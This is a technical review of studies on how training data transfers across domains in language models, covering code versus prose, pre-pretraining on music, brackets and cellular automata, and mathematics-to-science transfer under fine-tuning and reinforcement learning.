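Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models from five families, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tested them on language and general knowledge, mathematics, and programming. They report 3,331 experiments, which presumably includes separate tests as well as training runs, since 14 models and a few dozen versions of the data would give only several hundred fine-tuned models.

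To check whether code helped at all, they first compared each model in four states: not fine-tuned, fine-tuned on code, fine-tuned on English, and fine-tuned on half of each. One of the two states with code scored best on 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, all code-writing tasks, and 64% of language tasks. The language result is weak evidence because two of the four states include code, so chance alone would give 50%. If any fine-tuning usually beats none, chance would give 67%, since two of the three fine-tuned states include code. The English set also contained different questions from the code set, so the two differ in subject as well as form.

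The altered copies make a better comparison, because they all answer the same exercises. Nearly every alteration lowered scores. Changes to structure lowered them more than changes to meaning did, especially in mathematics and programming, and the difference was clearer in larger models.

The two classes are an awkward fit, though. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as changes to structure, yet models trained on them often matched or beat models trained on real code, except at writing code. They did so with far fewer tokens. Models trained on numbered steps in prose generally did worst, although the steps describe the same procedure. The imaginary language also counts as a change to structure, even though it keeps the structure and replaces the words. An average over such a mixed class is weak evidence about the effect of structure. The individual results suggest, more narrowly, that it helps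 to keep loops and branches visible on the page, whether as keywords, capital letters or arrows.

Code with nonsense keywords or misleading comments stayed competitive. Waheed and colleagues think that models exploit surface regularities that survive the corruption. False comments might also have little effect on a model already trained on Python. None of the thirteen alterations deliberately broke the logic, for example by changing `t > 0` to `t < 0` or putting the lines in the wrong order, so the experiment can't show that models would learn as much from programs that make no sense.

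Waheed and colleagues also trained models on one programming language at a time, with about 12,000 examples each. Python often led on language tasks, perhaps because it looks more like English. Java and Rust often ranked near the top in mathematics, where Python, PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript did consistently worse as a group. The researchers suspect that the extra structural detail in languages like Rust helps, but describe the differences between groups of languages as small. The code-writing scores also need some caution, because GPT-4o-mini graded them and had written the training answers.

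### Simple and complex programs

If code helps because it displays branching procedures, programs with more branches might help more. *Not All Code Is Equal* (Twist, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using cyclomatic complexity, a standard software engineering measure of the number of independent paths through a program. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points plus one. The `warm_days` function has two decision points, the loop and the `if`, so its complexity is 3. Another `if` to skip missing readings would raise it to 4. A function that only adds two numbers has a complexity of 1.

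Twist and colleagues built two collections of code. One used competition problems for which many programmers had submitted correct solutions, so they could choose simple and complicated solutions to the same problem. The other used exercises with one solution each, so more complex code generally meant a harder problem. They divided each collection into five sets by complexity and added a sixth that mixed all the levels. Every set had 8,087 examples. They then did the same with program length instead of complexity. They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion weights on each set and, as a baseline, on 8,087 conversations without code.

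They report that reasoning scores typically peak with code of intermediate complexity. These results are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and are plain averages of its scores on six reasoning tests. The baseline without code averages 36.3.

| Training set | Same problems: mean complexity | Score | Different problems: mean complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 7.8 | 41.8 | 0.6 | 39.1 |
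| Second | 9.9 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 38.2 |
| Middle | 14.0 | 41.8 | 2.0 | 39.4 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 41.7 | 3.9 | 40.9 |
| Most complex | 43.0 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 41.1 |
| Mixture | 18.8 | 42.2 | 3.8 | 41.3 |

When the problems stay the same, the best and worst complexity levels are one point apart. Much of that gap could be noise, because the two simplest sets of different problems have scores 0.9 points apart even though their complexity is almost identical. Average complexities below 1 probably mean that many snippets contained no function to measure.

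With different problems, scores rise by almost three points from the second level to the most complex. Twist and colleagues note that the best levels in the two collections have a similar complexity, about 10, and suggest that this is the useful range for Qwen models. But the most complex exercises are also harder, and their solutions average 30 lines instead of 8. Training on them therefore involves more text, so the gain may have little to do with branching.

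The pattern also varies between models. Mistral-7B did best with very simple or very complex code, while some Llama scores fell steadily as complexity rose. Mistral's baseline scores are suspiciously low, at 5% on school-level word problems and zero on a plain arithmetic test. It seems more likely that the model failed to put its answers in the expected format than that it couldn't add. If so, part of what it appears to learn from code is formatting.

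The study's main claim is that restricting the data to one level of complexity beat the mixture in 20 of 24 experiments, or 83%. But each experiment compared the best of five levels with a single mixture. If complexity made no difference and all six scores varied by chance, at least one level would beat the mixture five times in six, which is also 83%. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer one level of complexity to a varied collection.

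### The same problem in code and in prose

A model that has learned a procedure rather than just its notation should be able to use it when the notation changes. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested this with planning problems in three forms. For example, a dinner might need 12 minutes for the pasta, 20 for the sauce, and 3 to combine them. With enough cooks, the pasta and sauce can cook at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 20 + 3 = 23 minutes. In the prose version, the model gets a description of the steps and must find this time. In the graph version, it gets a list of which step leads to which, with the durations, and must find the longest path. In the code version, it gets a Python function that finds the longest path, along with its inputs, and must work out what the function returns.

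Lin and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on 225 problems in each of the three forms. They tried three kinds of SFT and one of RL. Models improved greatly on the form they were trained on, but training on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance on prose. A small Qwen model trained only on graphs added up all the times in prose problems, which would give 35 minutes in the dinner example.

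Lin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with physics and mathematics questions, each in prose and in Python, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Trained on | Physics in prose | Physics in code | Mathematics in prose | Mathematics in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics in prose | 47.5 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Physics in code | 28.0 | 59.5 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
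| Mathematics in prose | 15.5 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Mathematics in code | 18.0 | 42.5 | 24.0 | 58.5 |

Training on code gave the best scores on code but left the model far behind on prose, with 28.0% against 47.5% in physics and 24.0% against 40.5% in mathematics. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on code alone does not naturally transfer to prose.

The table has no score for the model before training, so a small gain is possible. There may have been one in physics, because the model trained on physics in code scored 28.0% on physics in prose, well above the two models trained on mathematics. There is no such sign in mathematics, where the model trained on mathematics in code scored lower on mathematics in prose than either physics model did.

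Symbolic practice was more useful as preparation. Lin and colleagues used RL to train the small Qwen model on planning graphs for 40 steps and then on prose for 40, and it solved 78.2% of the prose problems. It solved 69.8% after 80 steps of prose alone, and 43.1% when the prose came before the graphs. Replacing the graphs with 40 steps of code gave 38.2%, less than the 53.8% from 40 steps of prose alone. They attribute this to how slowly the model learned the code version, which left it with a weak foundation.

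In mathematics, code did work as preparation for prose. Training for 20 steps on code and then 20 on prose gave 43.5% on prose questions, compared with 38.5% for 40 steps on prose alone. In physics, the two schedules gave about the same result. So a procedure learned in code can carry over to prose, but this took further training on prose, and the code stage had to go well.

Lin and colleagues also found that success on a test problem correlated slightly better with having learned one training problem of very similar structure than with having learned many loosely similar ones. For the model trained on graphs and then prose, the correlations on prose problems were 0.265 and 0.245, respectively. The researchers interpret the transfer as a kind of analogy between particular problems. That would fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, but the difference between the correlations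 is too small to be conclusive.

### Reasoning in code and running it

Code might also help because it is a better notation to think in. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* without training any models. They gave six existing models 40 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding paths through graphs, and had them answer in three ways: by reasoning in prose, by writing a program and working out its output without running it, and by writing a program that a computer then ran.

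Accuracy was 17.21% with prose, 17.37% with programs that the model simulated, and 48.84% with the same programs when a computer ran them. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. In 33% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and simulating it did not, while the reverse happened in under 2%.

On these tasks, code helps because a machine can execute it. Models can write a correct program far more often than they can work through its steps without error. This finding is about how models answer, so code in the training data could still teach something that helps with prose. But it undercuts the idea that a model reasons better merely by writing its reasoning as code. A test that lets models run programs therefore measures something different from one that doesn't.

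### Tracing answers back to pretraining

Evidence from pretraining is scarcer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) traces a model's answers back to the pretraining documents that influenced them.

The obvious way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect with a formula called an influence function. Let $f$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer, and $L(d)$ its prediction error on document $d$. The influence of giving $d$ slightly more weight in training is

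$$I(d) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the direction in which moving the model's weights makes the answer more likely, and $-\nabla L(d)$ is the direction in which training on the document pushes them. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and it corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. The influence is large and positive when the document pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. For a large model, $H$ is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

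Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents for reasoning questions contained procedural knowledge, meaning that they showed how to reach a solution, for example with a formula or code. For finding the slope of a line through two points, a useful document might be a worked example with other points or a short script that calculates the slope.

This fits the idea that models learn methods from code and apply them elsewhere, but formulas contribute too. An influence score also only estimates the effect of a small change in training. It doesn't show whether the model learned the method itself from a document or a habit of writing out intermediate steps.

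### Logic, steps or tidy text

These experiments give little support to the claim that code teaches logic. A model that had learned the logic of a procedure should not lose most of that skill when the same problem is stated in prose, yet most of Lin and colleagues' models did. Differences in branching barely mattered when the problems stayed the same. The most direct test, altering the logic of the programs, is missing because Waheed and colleagues left it intact.

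Step-by-step form is a better explanation, but a sequence of steps alone is not enough, since numbered instructions in prose did worst. Pseudocode and flowcharts also show which steps repeat and which depend on a condition. If that information matters, it would help explain why Zhao and colleagues got better mathematical performance from clearly structured solutions than from bare programs.

Regularity probably also helps. Code with nonsense keywords remained useful, and in *Procedural Pretraining*, pretraining on strings of balanced brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding information in its context from 10% to 98%. But regularity can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the numbered steps, the flowcharts and the pseudocode, all presumably about equally regular, and they did not work equally well.

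Judging from the fine-tuning evidence, code most plausibly helps by showing the structure of a procedure openly, and it helps mainly with mathematics and programming. This is much less certain for pretraining. A model that is being fine-tuned can recognise a loop under a nonsense keyword because it has already read billions of tokens of working code. A model that starts from random weights lacks that knowledge, so damage to the code that is harmless in fine-tuning could be serious in pretraining. Training small models from scratch on the same altered programs, along with versions that have reversed conditions and shuffled lines, would show how much the logic matters.

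## Can data without words prepare a model for language?

Program code contains English words such as `return` even without its comments, but a piano piece written as a list of keys and timings contains no words and no facts about the world. If a model learns language better after training on piano music, it can't have picked up vocabulary or knowledge from the music. Either it learned some structure that music shares with language, or the training left its weights in a better state for learning in general.

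Researchers call this extra stage pre-pretraining, because it comes before ordinary pretraining on text. They usually measure its effect by how well the model then predicts text. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came at position $i$. The loss $L$ over $N$ tokens, and a related measure called perplexity, are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \quad \text{and} \quad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

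Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

### From piano music to Spanish

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and updates a running memory. They trained each network on one source, such as piano performances, Java code without comments, or Wikipedia in a human language. They then froze its internal weights and trained only its representations of Spanish words. Anything the network encoded about how words relate to one another therefore had to come from the first stage. They also gave every source a separate vocabulary, so the network had no built-in link even between "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish.

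| First stage | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Flat brackets | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Korean | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Training on music roughly halved the perplexity compared with training on random words. Training on Java lowered it further, with less than a tenth as much data as the random words or the brackets.

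The two bracket languages were meant to show which kind of structure helps. Both consist of paired numbers, with the first number in a pair acting as an opening bracket and its repeat as the closing one. In the nested language, the pair that opened last must close first, as in `7 3 3 9 9 7`. In the flat language, pairs can cross, as in `7 3 9 7 3 9`.

English sentences can nest in the same way. In "the dog that the cat chased slept", the inner pair is "cat" and "chased", and the outer pair is "dog" and "slept". According to a prominent hypothesis by Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, this ability to put structures inside structures is the core of the human language faculty. If so, the nested language should have been the better preparation, so the equal scores were surprising. In both languages, a model has to look back at earlier numbers and identify which are still unpaired. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky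 suggest that this simpler ability may be just as useful for language.

The comparison has a flaw, though. The distances between paired brackets in the flat language followed the typical distances between related words in Spanish. The flat language therefore carried a little information about Spanish, which may have made up for the lack of nesting.

Freezing the weights also limits what the experiment shows. It shows that a network can use structure learned from music to predict Spanish, but not that learning from music first reduces the amount of training needed on Spanish. A network free to adjust all its weights might quickly learn the same structure from Spanish itself.

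### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on artificial languages before training them on natural language. The second stage started from the weights learned in the first rather than from random numbers, and all the weights could still change. The artificial languages included nested brackets such as `([{}])`, shuffled brackets such as `([{])}`, and repeated sequences such as `123123`.

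They expected shuffled brackets to work best, because these contain dependencies within dependencies but a transformer can follow them by counting. Let $o_j(i)$ and $c_j(i)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets of type $j$ among the first $i$ symbols. A shuffled sequence of length $n$ is valid if, for every type $j$,

$$o_j(i) \ge c_j(i) \ \text{ at every position } i, \quad \text{and} \quad o_j(n) = c_j(n).$$

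A model can check that brackets of each type match by keeping one running count per type. If the brackets must also nest, the model has to remember the order in which they opened, which transformers learn less reliably for long sequences.

The main experiments used a model with 160 million weights and about 665 million tokens of web text. The first stage used about 30 million tokens for most sources and twice that for nested brackets. In the grammar test, the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan".

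| First stage | Loss on web text | Grammar score | Later text tokens saved per first-stage token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | – |
| Shuffled brackets | 3.741 | 71.8% | 7.15 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.57 |
| Repeated sequences | 3.792 | 71.4% | −0.25 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% | −5.97 |
| More web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 6.65 |

Shuffled and nested brackets lowered the loss by almost the same amount, but the nested ones took twice as long. In a larger test with 1 billion weights, a model that started on shuffled brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model without them (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion).

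The gain in prediction itself was much smaller. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports a reduction of about 0.6% in loss, or 2% in perplexity. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so matching even a slight improvement takes many more tokens.

In the last row of the table, each token of web text in the first stage apparently saved 6.65 tokens of the same kind of text later. This is odd, because a token of web text can't really be worth more than six others like it. The training schedule may be responsible. Hu and colleagues started each stage with very small weight adjustments and gradually increased them, so a model trained in two stages went through this gentle start twice. Chance may also play a part, since the difference in loss is not much larger than its uncertainty. The data must matter too, because random numbers did harm under the same schedule. But after subtracting the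 tokens used in the first stage, shuffled brackets saved about 31% of the tokens and extra web text about 28%, so the brackets themselves had little advantage over more web text.

The pairing rule seems to help. Hu and colleagues also generated data that matched how often short runs of symbols occur in shuffled brackets but ignored the rule, and this data helped less. But beyond the best amount, more training on the actual bracket data made the model worse at predicting text.

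To test whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets, researchers identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on text and disabled the other half of the heads. The remaining heads predicted text and judged grammar better than a random half did, though not as well as the full network. Disabling heads hurt judgements about word forms more than judgements about syntax and meaning, so the remaining heads probably deal mainly with sentence structure.

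This is good evidence that text training reuses parts of the network that formed during bracket training. It is weaker evidence that brackets gave those parts a special role, because attention heads that become important early might stay important whatever they first learned. Repeating the test with heads that formed during an early stage of text training would show whether brackets make a difference.

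### Grids that follow a hidden rule

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, according to a rule that depends only on each cell and its neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a cell is either alive or dead, and a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the handwritten rule with a small neural network whose weights they chose at random and kept fixed. Each new set of weights gives a new rule, so the supply of rules is practically endless.

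Their grids have 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. To turn a grid into tokens, they cut it into 36 squares of four cells. Each square is one token, so there are $10^4 = 10{,}000$ possible tokens. The language model reads one grid after another and predicts the next token. Since every sequence follows a different rule, the model can't memorize the answer and has to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the sequence.

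After 164 million tokens of data from the automata, Lee and colleagues trained the models on ordinary data. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82 on web text, from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematics and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code. Across their main experiments, with models of up to 3 billion weights, perplexity improved by up to 6% and training was up to 1.6 times as fast. At that speed, a model needs about 63% as many tokens, including those from the automata, to match the final perplexity of a model trained only on ordinary data.

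The text control is stronger here than in the bracket study. Using the same amount of web text in the first stage left perplexity on web text at 14.66 to 14.69, so training in two stages did not help by itself. Even 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text helped less than the automata.

Lee and colleagues then reset different parts of the network after the first stage. Resetting attention did the most harm, while keeping the other main layers, which process each position separately, hurt later learning on web text. The trained models had 22 times as many heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token as models with random weights. Such heads help a model continue a pattern it has seen before, but models also learn to do this from ordinary text, so the automata may only have led the models to learn it sooner. A better scale or spread of starting weights is unlikely to explain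 the whole benefit, because training on automata worked better than setting attention weights to imitate simple statistics of trained ones.

Gains in skill were less consistent. On the GSM8K word problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Scores on a programming test did not improve significantly. On a selection of BigBench tasks, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. The models may therefore have produced more varied answers without becoming more likely to be right on a single attempt.

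### Lower loss, same grammar

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared several wordless sources of initial training data for GPT-2 small, a small transformer. These included piano music, protein sequences, single-row cellular automata, random numbers, and sentences from an artificial grammar with numbers for words. The model then learned English, Dutch and Chinese from collections of about 100 to 140 million tokens each.

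With every source, the loss was equal to or lower than the loss without a first stage. Music, the artificial grammar and the simpler automata lowered it most. After training on these sources, the attention weights changed less during language training, which suggests that they had started closer to values that work for language. Even random numbers helped slightly. This suggests that at least some of the gain came from a better starting point rather than from structure shared with language.

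Scores on language tests barely changed. Among the wordless sources, the simpler automata raised average scores the most, by 0.4 percentage points without further training for the tests and 0.7 points with it, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Scores on syntax tests, where structured data should help most, rose by no more than two points. Training first on English Wikipedia instead lowered the loss far more and raised test scores without further training by 1.2 points, a gain clearly above zero.

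On grammar, this result conflicts less with the bracket study than it seems. Hu and colleagues report better linguistic generalization, but the rise from 71.0% to 71.8% is no larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and training on random numbers gave 71.2%. Training on brackets clearly improved the prediction of a word list repeated from earlier in the same passage, lowering loss from 3.393 to 3.297, while more web text lowered it only to 3.354. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a model can lower it by predicting repeated names and phrases better, without learning any more grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit persists in larger models but does not come from grammar.

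### When is more text better?

The studies do disagree about efficiency. Wordless data matched or beat extra text in the studies by Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, but did much worse in the one by Veitsman and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the models had different amounts of other text. The extra web text in the bracket study came from the same collection as the main training data and added only about 5% to it, so it probably contained little new. In the automata study, the model later read 9 billion tokens of web text. For a model with only about 100 million tokens of English, Wikipedia adds many new words, facts and constructions.

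The studies also used different amounts of first-stage training. Hu and colleagues compared brackets with an equal, small amount of text, whereas Veitsman and colleagues ran each first stage until the model stopped improving much. A long first stage favours text, because a model can keep learning useful things from Wikipedia after it has learned all it can from a simple artificial language.

If this explanation is right, wordless data is least useful where people most need a substitute for text, as in languages with few written sources. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* supports this conclusion, reporting that when text is scarce, training repeatedly on the same text helps more than any of the artificial data tested, and that what a model learns from artificial data fades once it starts training on language.

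Other results differ on whether the benefit fades with more language training. In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained small transformers, the smallest with 33,000 weights, on piano music and then on English. Music improved perplexity by 26% after one pass through the English data, but by 11.8% once learning had levelled off. By contrast, the advantage from automata lasted through 98 billion tokens of text in a model with 3 billion weights, and *Procedural Pretraining* reports that benefits from abstract data survive further fine-tuning. Whether the gain lasts may depend on both the initial training data and the size of the model.

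Piano music and Spanish have little in common, so at least one thing these networks learn is very general. The best candidate is the ability to look back through a sequence, find what matters and use it to predict what comes next. Predicting flat brackets requires this ability, repeated word lists test it, and training on the automata strengthened the attention heads that perform it. But this is one basic mechanism, and models also learn it from ordinary text. Training on more brackets made models worse at English, which should not have happened if practice on any structured material built a broad general ability. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would also predict transfer of a single shared mechanism, even between domains that look nothing alike.

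## Does training in mathematics help with science and other subjects?

Mathematics is used in many other subjects. Many physics problems, for example, end in a calculation, so a model that calculates better should solve more of them. Mathematics is also one of the easiest domains for reinforcement learning, so if mathematical skill carries over, developers can make a model better at science without collecting much science data.

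An early result looked promising. In 2022, Google researchers trained PaLM, a general language model, further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The resulting model, Minerva, solved nearly a third of about 200 undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry, biology, economics and other sciences.

Minerva's success is only weak evidence that training in mathematics alone helps with science, though. A physics paper contains equations, but it also explains what the symbols stand for and when the equations apply. Minerva may have learned its science directly from the scientific text in its training data, with no transfer from mathematics. To find out, researchers have to train models on one domain at a time and test them on both.

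### Mathematics alone, science alone

In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one on science questions, one on mathematics problems and one on both. Language models wrote the multiple-choice science questions, each with ten options, from papers in the journal *Nature Communications*. The mathematics problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

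They tested science with three multiple-choice collections. GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate subjects, and MMLU-Pro has harder versions of general examination questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Trained on | GPQA | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro | Science average | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.0 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 55.5 |
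| Mathematics | 20.5 | 17.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| Science | 25.8 | 24.4 | 42.0 | 30.7 | 57.0 |
| Both | 29.8 | 24.3 | 42.4 | 32.1 | 58.7 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points and lowered all three science scores. Training on science raised science by 6.2 points and mathematics by 1.5. The 1.5-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.6 to 0.8 points for these two scores.

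The "science" questions also contained a lot of mathematics. Liu and colleagues drew their papers from nine disciplines, including mathematics, and a language model they used to sort the questions by type classified 40% as calculation or derivation. So even if the gain in mathematics is real, part of it may come from practising mathematics.

Differences in answer format make transfer in the other direction harder to judge. All the science tests were multiple choice, like the science training, while MATH problems ask for a number or an expression. The model trained on mathematics scored 20.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to choose an option in some of its answers. Format can't explain the whole benefit of science training, though, because accuracy kept rising after step 20, when about 95% of the science-trained model's answers were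 already in a usable form.

### Four domains compared

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added two domains that have little to do with science: logic and puzzles. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 problems from a single domain at a time. In the logic problems, the model had to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. The puzzles were a mixture of 36 other types. The science problems were all multiple choice.

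The table shows how many percentage points each score rose during training:

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Science training raised mathematics scores about four-fifths as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training raised science scores only a third as much as science training did. Logic and puzzle scores rose substantially only after training on logic or puzzles.

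But training in every subject tested helped with mathematics. Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised the MATH-500 score by 24 points, though such puzzles are unlikely to have taught the model much algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that RL on almost any problem helps the model use it. Some of the gain may have come only from the model finishing its solutions and putting the answer in the right place more often, as with the counterexamples of Zouak and colleagues.

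The puzzle-trained model's gain on MATH-500 is a rough estimate of how much any RL training would have raised the score. Mathematics training raised it by 7.5 points more than puzzle training did, and science training by 2.6 points more. The 2.6-point difference is too small to rely on, because the four runs' starting scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% even though all four started from the same base model.

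The model scored 9.6 points lower in science after training on mathematics than after training on puzzles. Mathematics was the least useful of the four training sources for GPQA and left the model at 19.6%, which is below chance. The model had started at about 10%, so it must often have given no valid answer at first. Much of the 27-point gain from science training may therefore come from practice at choosing an option. This can't explain why puzzles helped more than mathematics, unless some of the puzzles also taught the model to follow formatting instructions.

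### The order of training

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on two domains in succession. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the differences in score from a model trained only on the tested domain. The first number is for training on the other domain before the tested one, and the second is for training on it after.

| Tested domain | Score when trained alone | Mathematics before / after | Science before / after | Logic before / after | Puzzles before / after |
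|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8 | – | −5.0 / +0.5 | +0.1 / −0.6 | −3.1 / −4.0 |
| Science | 38.3 | +2.5 / −12.9 | – | −0.2 / −0.8 | +0.7 / −0.8 |
| Logic | 88.1 | −0.3 / −2.1 | −7.6 / −5.1 | – | −1.1 / 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 20.2 | −1.7 / −0.5 | +1.7 / −1.1 | +0.1 / +0.3 | – |

(These scores come from separate tests after training, and they differ from the scores recorded during it. The mathematics-trained model, for example, had scored 66.3% on MATH-500 at its last training step.)

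Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, both slightly better than training on one subject alone. With the order reversed, the scores were 77.8% and 25.4%. The fall in science is a clear case of forgetting. Mathematics came last, so training on science first seems instead to have made the model worse at learning mathematics.

Each of these figures is a single result, but the same pattern appears when a third domain is added. Yang and colleagues tried all six training orders of mathematics, science and puzzles, and all six of mathematics, science and logic. Science scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% in the six sequences where mathematics came before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% in the six where science came before mathematics. Mathematics scores were also higher when mathematics came before science, at 80.5% to 84.0% compared with 77.0%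 to 79.7%.

Nobody has explained this drop. Training on mathematics might make the model lose the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since 25.4% is about what guessing would give. But training on logic and puzzles after science lowered the science score by less than a point, and the logic problems weren't multiple choice either. Perhaps mathematics and science use more of the same weights, so training on one disturbs the other more.

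Mixing the domains avoided most of the damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. The worst sequence (science, then mathematics, then logic) gave 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8% on the same subjects. For mathematics alone, the best sequence beat the mixture, with 84.0%.

### From physics to mathematics

A physics problem usually contains some mathematics, so physics is a good place to look for transfer in the other direction. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, collected problems from more than 100 textbooks and fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 of them with worked solutions. They tested the models on other problems from the collection, on MATH-500, and on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school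 students. The table gives the percentages before and after fine-tuning:

| Model size | Physics | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 13.7 → 19.0 | 62.4 → 63.2 | 0 → 6.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.3 → 32.9 | 76.0 → 81.6 | 0 → 13.3 |
| 14 billion | 27.7 → 40.2 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 0 → 22.5 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that skills learned in physics can transfer to mathematics. The larger models did improve at mathematics, but physics may not be the reason. The worked solutions came from QwQ-32B, an even larger model trained to reason at length. The models trained on them could have learned its way of working through a problem, which would help in mathematics whatever the solutions were about. The zeros on AIME are also suspicious, because a model that scored 80% on MATH-500 would probably solve at least one problem in 16 runs. It may have failed to finish its answers or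 to put them in the format needed for grading.

In *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much the style of the solutions matters. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to make 80,000 physics problems from research papers, then fine-tuned models on the same problems with two kinds of solution. One was R1's own reasoning, typically about 10,000 tokens long. For the other, R1 received a list of the essential logical steps and wrote them up as a connected argument of about 1,100 tokens.

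Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on three outside physics tests when trained on the short solutions, compared with 36.3% when trained on the long ones. For a version of Qwen already trained to imitate R1, the short solutions raised the average from 44.3% to 52.3%, but for a Llama base model they lowered it from 38.0% to 31.0%. The way a solution is written can therefore change scores by five to eight points while the physics stays the same. That is about as much as the larger models gained on MATH-500 in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Testing how training on 4,000 of QwQ's solutions in another subject affects mathematics scores would help show whether physics caused that gain.

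### Estimating transfer from gradients

Training a separate model for every pair of domains to measure transfer takes a lot of compute. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, that estimates transfer during training and uses the estimate to choose what to train the model on next.

It relies on gradients. The gradient for a domain is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the model's error in that domain rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for domains A and B, $L_B(\theta)$ the loss in domain B with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ the size of the step. After a step of training on A, the loss in B is approximately

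$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient for questions about tables was (3, 4). If the gradient for mathematics was (4, 3), the product $g_A \cdot g_B$ would be 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. A training step on mathematics with a learning rate of 0.01 would then lower the loss on tables by about 0.24. If the mathematics gradient was (4, −3), the product would be zero, and the same step would leave the loss on tables about the same. If it was (0, −5), the product would be −20, and the loss on tables would rise by about 0.20.

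To compare directions without regard to size, the method divides the product by the lengths of the two gradients. This gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

All the gradients in the example have length 5, so the three cosines are 0.96, 0 and −0.8.

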